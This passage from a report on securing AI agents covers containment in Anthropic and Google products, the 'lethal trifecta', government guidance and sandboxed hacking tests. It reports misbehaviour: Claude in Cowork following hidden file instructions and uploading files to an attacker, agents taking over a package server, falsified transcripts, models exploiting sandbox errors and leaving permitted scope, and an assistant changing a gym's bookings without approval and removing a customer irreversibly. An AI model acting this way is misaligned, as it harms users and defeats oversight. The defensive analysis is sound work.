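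CoSAI recommends running agents in temporary environments that the operator destroys after each task, and letting agents propose code but not deploy it. Both measures would leave less to clean up after misuse. The operator should save the logs elsewhere before destroying the environment, or the evidence will be lost.

Deciding to stop an agent can take longer than the technical work of stopping it. Someone on duty needs the authority to act without waiting for a manager, and a company that depends on its agents will hesitate unless people can take over their work. Haigh advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. Cyber Daily reports that government agencies similarly recommend testing response plans and training teams before an incident.

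### Adding defenders to the range

AISI plans to add active defences to its cyber ranges, which would allow a direct test of whether defenders can respond to attacks in time. The same models could attack the same network with and without a working security team. The attacks should come without warning, including on nights and weekends. The network would also need realistic everyday activity, because otherwise every alert would be real and the team wouldn't face the base-rate problem.

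Zero Energy's attackers began without credentials for the company's network, so some test runs should start with an agent that has valid access and misuses it. Testers would record the first harmful action, the first alert, the decision to act and the agent's last action. The slowest responses matter most, because a team that usually stops an agent in 20 minutes but takes a weekend in one case out of ten would fail to stop a 15-hour attack in those slow cases.

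Reports of real incidents could supply the same times if the law required companies to include them. If defenders consistently contained misuse before it did serious harm, in both the ranges and the reported incidents, that would be good evidence that they can respond in time. The evidence would need renewing with each generation of models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve Zero Energy but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. If companies keep finding misuse weeks later in reviews of old records, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, they will have to rely mainly on limits set before an agent starts work.

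## How deployed systems combine these defences

Commercial agents already combine limits set in advance with trained models, filters and requests for approval. No single combination suits every agent. A mail assistant needs to send messages, so its developer has to allow this and guard against misuse. A laboratory that measures how well a model can hack has to switch off the filters that would block the work, so it relies on isolation.

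### Three Anthropic products

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products. Its chat service, claude.ai, can also run code. Claude Code works on a programmer's own computer, and Claude Cowork does office work for people who may not know how to program.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits outside the model | Code runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container, and its files last for one session | The operating system restricts writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default | Code runs in a virtual machine that can open the user's chosen folder, and a filter limits where it can connect |
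| What depends on the model | Ignoring instructions planted in web pages and connected services | The same, plus auto mode's judgement of risky actions | Ignoring instructions planted in files and connected services |
| What the user decides | Which services to connect | Whether to trust a project, and whether to allow exceptions | Which folder and services to connect, within limits an administrator can set |
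| Reported failures | None specific to this product | Some project settings took effect before the user agreed to trust the project | Files leaked through an approved connection |

Code that Claude runs in claude.ai cannot reach the user's own files, so a takeover would mainly threaten Anthropic's servers and its other customers. Claude Code needs the programmer's files and command line to be useful, so Anthropic lets it read files but restricts what it can write and where it can connect. After the internal exercise in which an employee pasted in a harmful prompt, Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and connections could have stopped the leak. Its model-level defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the request came from the user.

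Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In three of them, code ran before the user answered the prompt asking whether to trust a project. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it processes the project's settings.

Another outside report revealed the leak in Cowork. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them and uploaded other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic now treats approving a destination as permission to use everything it offers. OpenAI's package server caused a similar problem that summer.

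To fix the leak, Anthropic added a filter that lets through only requests that carry the session's own token. The filter runs inside the virtual machine, so an agent that took full control of that machine might be able to disable the filter. Only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive such a takeover.

Anthropic also loosened Cowork's design to make it more reliable. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception, but any fault at startup made the product unusable. The loop that calls the model now runs outside, while the code it executes stays inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. It also moved locally installed connector programs outside, where the virtual machine doesn't limit what they can reach, so administrators have to decide which ones to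 allow.

Isolation also limits what the company's security team can see. Endpoint protection can't inspect Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve its logs afterwards. Anthropic admits that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

Anthropic reports that established components such as gVisor and the virtual machine software have held up, while parts Anthropic wrote itself have failed. This is a good reason to avoid custom security code, but the record is short. The package server that agents took over at OpenAI was also an established product, so a long history of use is not enough protection against capable models.

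Anthropic says it aims to contain the agent first and shape the model's behaviour second. About 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on the Gray Swan benchmark, but 5% to 6% succeeded after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic also held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in April because of the damage it could do. Anthropic's practice therefore draws on all four views of how to secure agents.

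### Limiting a browser agent to relevant sites

A virtual machine would do less to contain a browser agent, because much of what the agent could damage is on websites where the user is already logged in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's alternative, which limits the sites an agent can use for each task.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The design calls for one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click. The recipe site goes on the first list and the grocer's site on the second. The browser withholds content from all other sites, including adverts embedded in a page. Before the agent visits a new site, a separate check determines whether the site is relevant to the task.

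Another model, the User Alignment Critic, can veto each proposed action. It receives a description of the action but no raw text from web pages, much like the judge in Claude Code's auto mode. Chrome also asks the user to confirm certain steps. It identifies banking and medical sites from a fixed list, but relies on the agent to recognise when a purchase or message is sensitive. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause".

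The browser can enforce the lists reliably, but a version of the critic helps decide which sites go on them. If the critic wrongly accepts a site, the browser will enforce the wrong boundary. As of December 2025, Google had implemented only one part of this design, the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Google Cloud later named the critic among the protections in Chrome's auto browse feature.

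Outsiders have checked parts of the Anthropic and Google systems, but no one has independently measured how well either works as a whole. Anthropic published the code for Claude Code's sandbox, and outside reports exposed the failures in Claude Code and Cowork. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches of Chrome's boundaries. Such reports can show that a limit failed, but not how often it holds. Parker gives no success rates for attacks on Chrome's agent, and most of the figures for Anthropic's systems come from Anthropic itself.

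### Three properties that are dangerous together

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar mix of classifiers and fixed controls outside the model that no text can override. It treats classifiers as a complement, because fixed controls alone may make an agent less useful. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, so its agreement with two of them is not independent confirmation.

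Under the brief's division of responsibility, developers train models to resist attack, the companies that deploy agents isolate them and restrict their access, and users decide what the agents may do. Much of this is existing practice. For example, some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent works without the user's credentials.

The brief's most useful proposal builds on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is at high risk of leaking data if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta based a rule on this idea in 2025, allowing an unsupervised agent at most two of three similar properties. The rule is broader than the trifecta because its third property also covers the power to change data or systems. For a mail agent, the Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, narrowing the agent's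 access to the inbox, or allowing messages only to approved recipients.

A company can apply this rule without knowing how the model works. But an agent that satisfies it can still do harm. For example, an agent with no access to private data or sensitive systems could attack somebody else's computer.

### What governments advise

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is stricter. The agency wrote it with five others from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and a person should approve any high-impact action in advance. The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and METR's discovery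 of falsified transcripts supports this precaution.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice about low-risk tasks after ABC News reported that an assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval. The assistant reserved classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The risk in this seemingly low-risk task came from what the assistant could change, so a company should classify tasks by the access they involve as well as by what the user asks for.

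Anthropic itself goes well beyond this advice. The company says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

None of this guidance is law. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency that helped write it, calls it guidance. A company can impose parts of it on its staff through settings they cannot change, or on partners through contracts. General laws still apply to agents. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires appropriate security for personal data whatever software processes it. Australia has agreed to consider mandatory incident reporting but does not yet require it.

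### Comparing three deployments

The same four questions give different answers for a mail assistant, a coding agent and a laboratory test:

| | Purchasing assistant | Coding agent with a company's repository | Test of a model's hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it read? | Mail from anyone, and the company's contracts | The company's code, plus packages, documentation and bug reports that outsiders may have written | The exercise and anything else in the test environment |
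| What can it change? | Mail, and the details that accounts staff rely on | Project files, and live systems if it has the keys | The simulated network, and real systems if the isolation fails |
| Where can data leave? | In any message it sends | Through network connections and published code | Through the link to the model and any gap in the isolation |
| Who can stop it? | An employee, if messages wait for approval, or an administrator | The programmer, whoever reviews the code, or an administrator | An automatic monitor or the staff on duty |

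### The purchasing assistant

The purchasing assistant has all three properties in Willison's trifecta. The six agencies describe an invented scenario with a very similar agent, which has broad access to a company's finances, mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

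Splitting the work between two agents would keep the dangerous combination out of the one that runs unattended. That agent would process incoming invoices under a fixed plan, as in CaMeL. It could send invoice details to the accounts department and acknowledge receipt, but it couldn't open contracts. The other agent could find contracts for an employee but couldn't read incoming mail. Suppliers write parts of contracts too, so an employee would approve anything this agent sent, and software would check each recipient against the contract's permitted readers.

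Accounts software would still have to check bank details against its records, and a well-trained model and a filter might catch other deceptions. This arrangement is a proposal combining published designs. Researchers have tested its checks mainly on benchmarks, so a company would need to try it on its own mail.

The company would lose some convenience. If a supplier used an invoice to ask for a signed copy of its contract, an employee would have to handle the request. The assistant also couldn't resolve a late delivery by itself, because that requires both the supplier's mail and the contract.

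A company should not run an unattended assistant that reads mail from anyone, opens any contract and writes to any address. Contracts are usually sensitive, so the six agencies' advice would rule out the second agent as well. A company that cannot tolerate a single leaked contract should follow that advice and keep agents away from its contracts.

### A coding agent in a company's repository

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, runs on a programmer's computer without network access by default and can write only to the project folder and temporary files. It has to ask before exceeding these limits. If the project contains a folder of Codex's own settings, Codex cannot change it. This protects against the weakness in Amp, the coding agent that could edit the list of commands it was allowed to run.

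The cloud version of Codex works in two stages. During setup, it can use the network and the project's secrets to install what it needs. It then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline. By default, an agent hijacked by text in the code would therefore have neither the secrets nor an internet connection to send them over.

In a May post, OpenAI (2026) describes the stricter rules for its own staff. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees cannot override administrators' requirements. A second model reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, and if the review fails or times out, the action does not run. Actions within the sandbox skip this review, so the safety of routine work depends on what administrators allow there.

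OpenAI also logs the user's request and each approval decision alongside the agent's actions. When endpoint protection raises an alert, another AI agent uses these records to explain what Codex was trying to do, and the security team reviews its analysis. This provides some of the context that ordinary logs lack. OpenAI has published the second model's default review policy, but its post doesn't report how often that model makes mistakes.

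Many coding agents also need a service that requires a key. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the key to each request, so the agent can use the key but cannot copy it. A hijacked agent could still misuse that service or send data to any other permitted site. The guide also warns that projects often contain forgotten passwords, which an agent can read even if it can't change any files.

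A sandbox does not make the agent's code safe to run elsewhere. The code may later run on live systems with much broader permissions, so someone other than the agent should review and test it first.

These limits slow the work down. Codex uses stored web results by default, which may be out of date, and it has to ask before downloading a new package. Anthropic warns that stronger isolation with gVisor can also make programs that constantly open and close files run 10 to 200 times slower.

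Codex can also run with no sandbox and no approvals, a mode that OpenAI marks as "not recommended". A company should not use this mode on a computer that holds keys to live systems. If the company could not tolerate a single wrong change to customers' records, it should also not let agents deploy code, even when they are sandboxed.

### A laboratory testing a model's hacking ability

A hacking exercise would satisfy Meta's rule, because the test environment contains no private data or sensitive systems. Yet exercises like this led to real break-ins in 2026. Anthropic concluded that an advanced agent can be a substantial threat even in an environment that contains nothing sensitive. It also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. A laboratory that runs models without those safeguards needs much stronger isolation and monitoring.

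Anthropic now asks outside testers to disconnect the sandbox, monitor each run, and have the model itself try to escape before an evaluation begins. The escape attempt should take place offline and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often leave the permitted scope when a task is impossible. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims about the environment that may be false.

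In its own tests, Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox to reach outside systems. Models had exploited several configuration errors but had not compromised anything outside. Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR when it published these findings on 31 August.

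A laboratory shouldn't relax a model's isolation just because the model has passed an alignment test. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had found no sign of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for this behaviour.

An offline test is less realistic and can't measure how well a model uses live services. Checking the sandbox before every evaluation also takes time. If the model needs particular tools, staff can copy them into the sandbox beforehand.

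Anthropic still allows some tests with internet access, but says it will first work with the testers to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope. This is hard to do, since AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing online. A laboratory that cannot do it should not give a model without safeguards access to the internet, even if this leaves part of the model's ability unmeasured.
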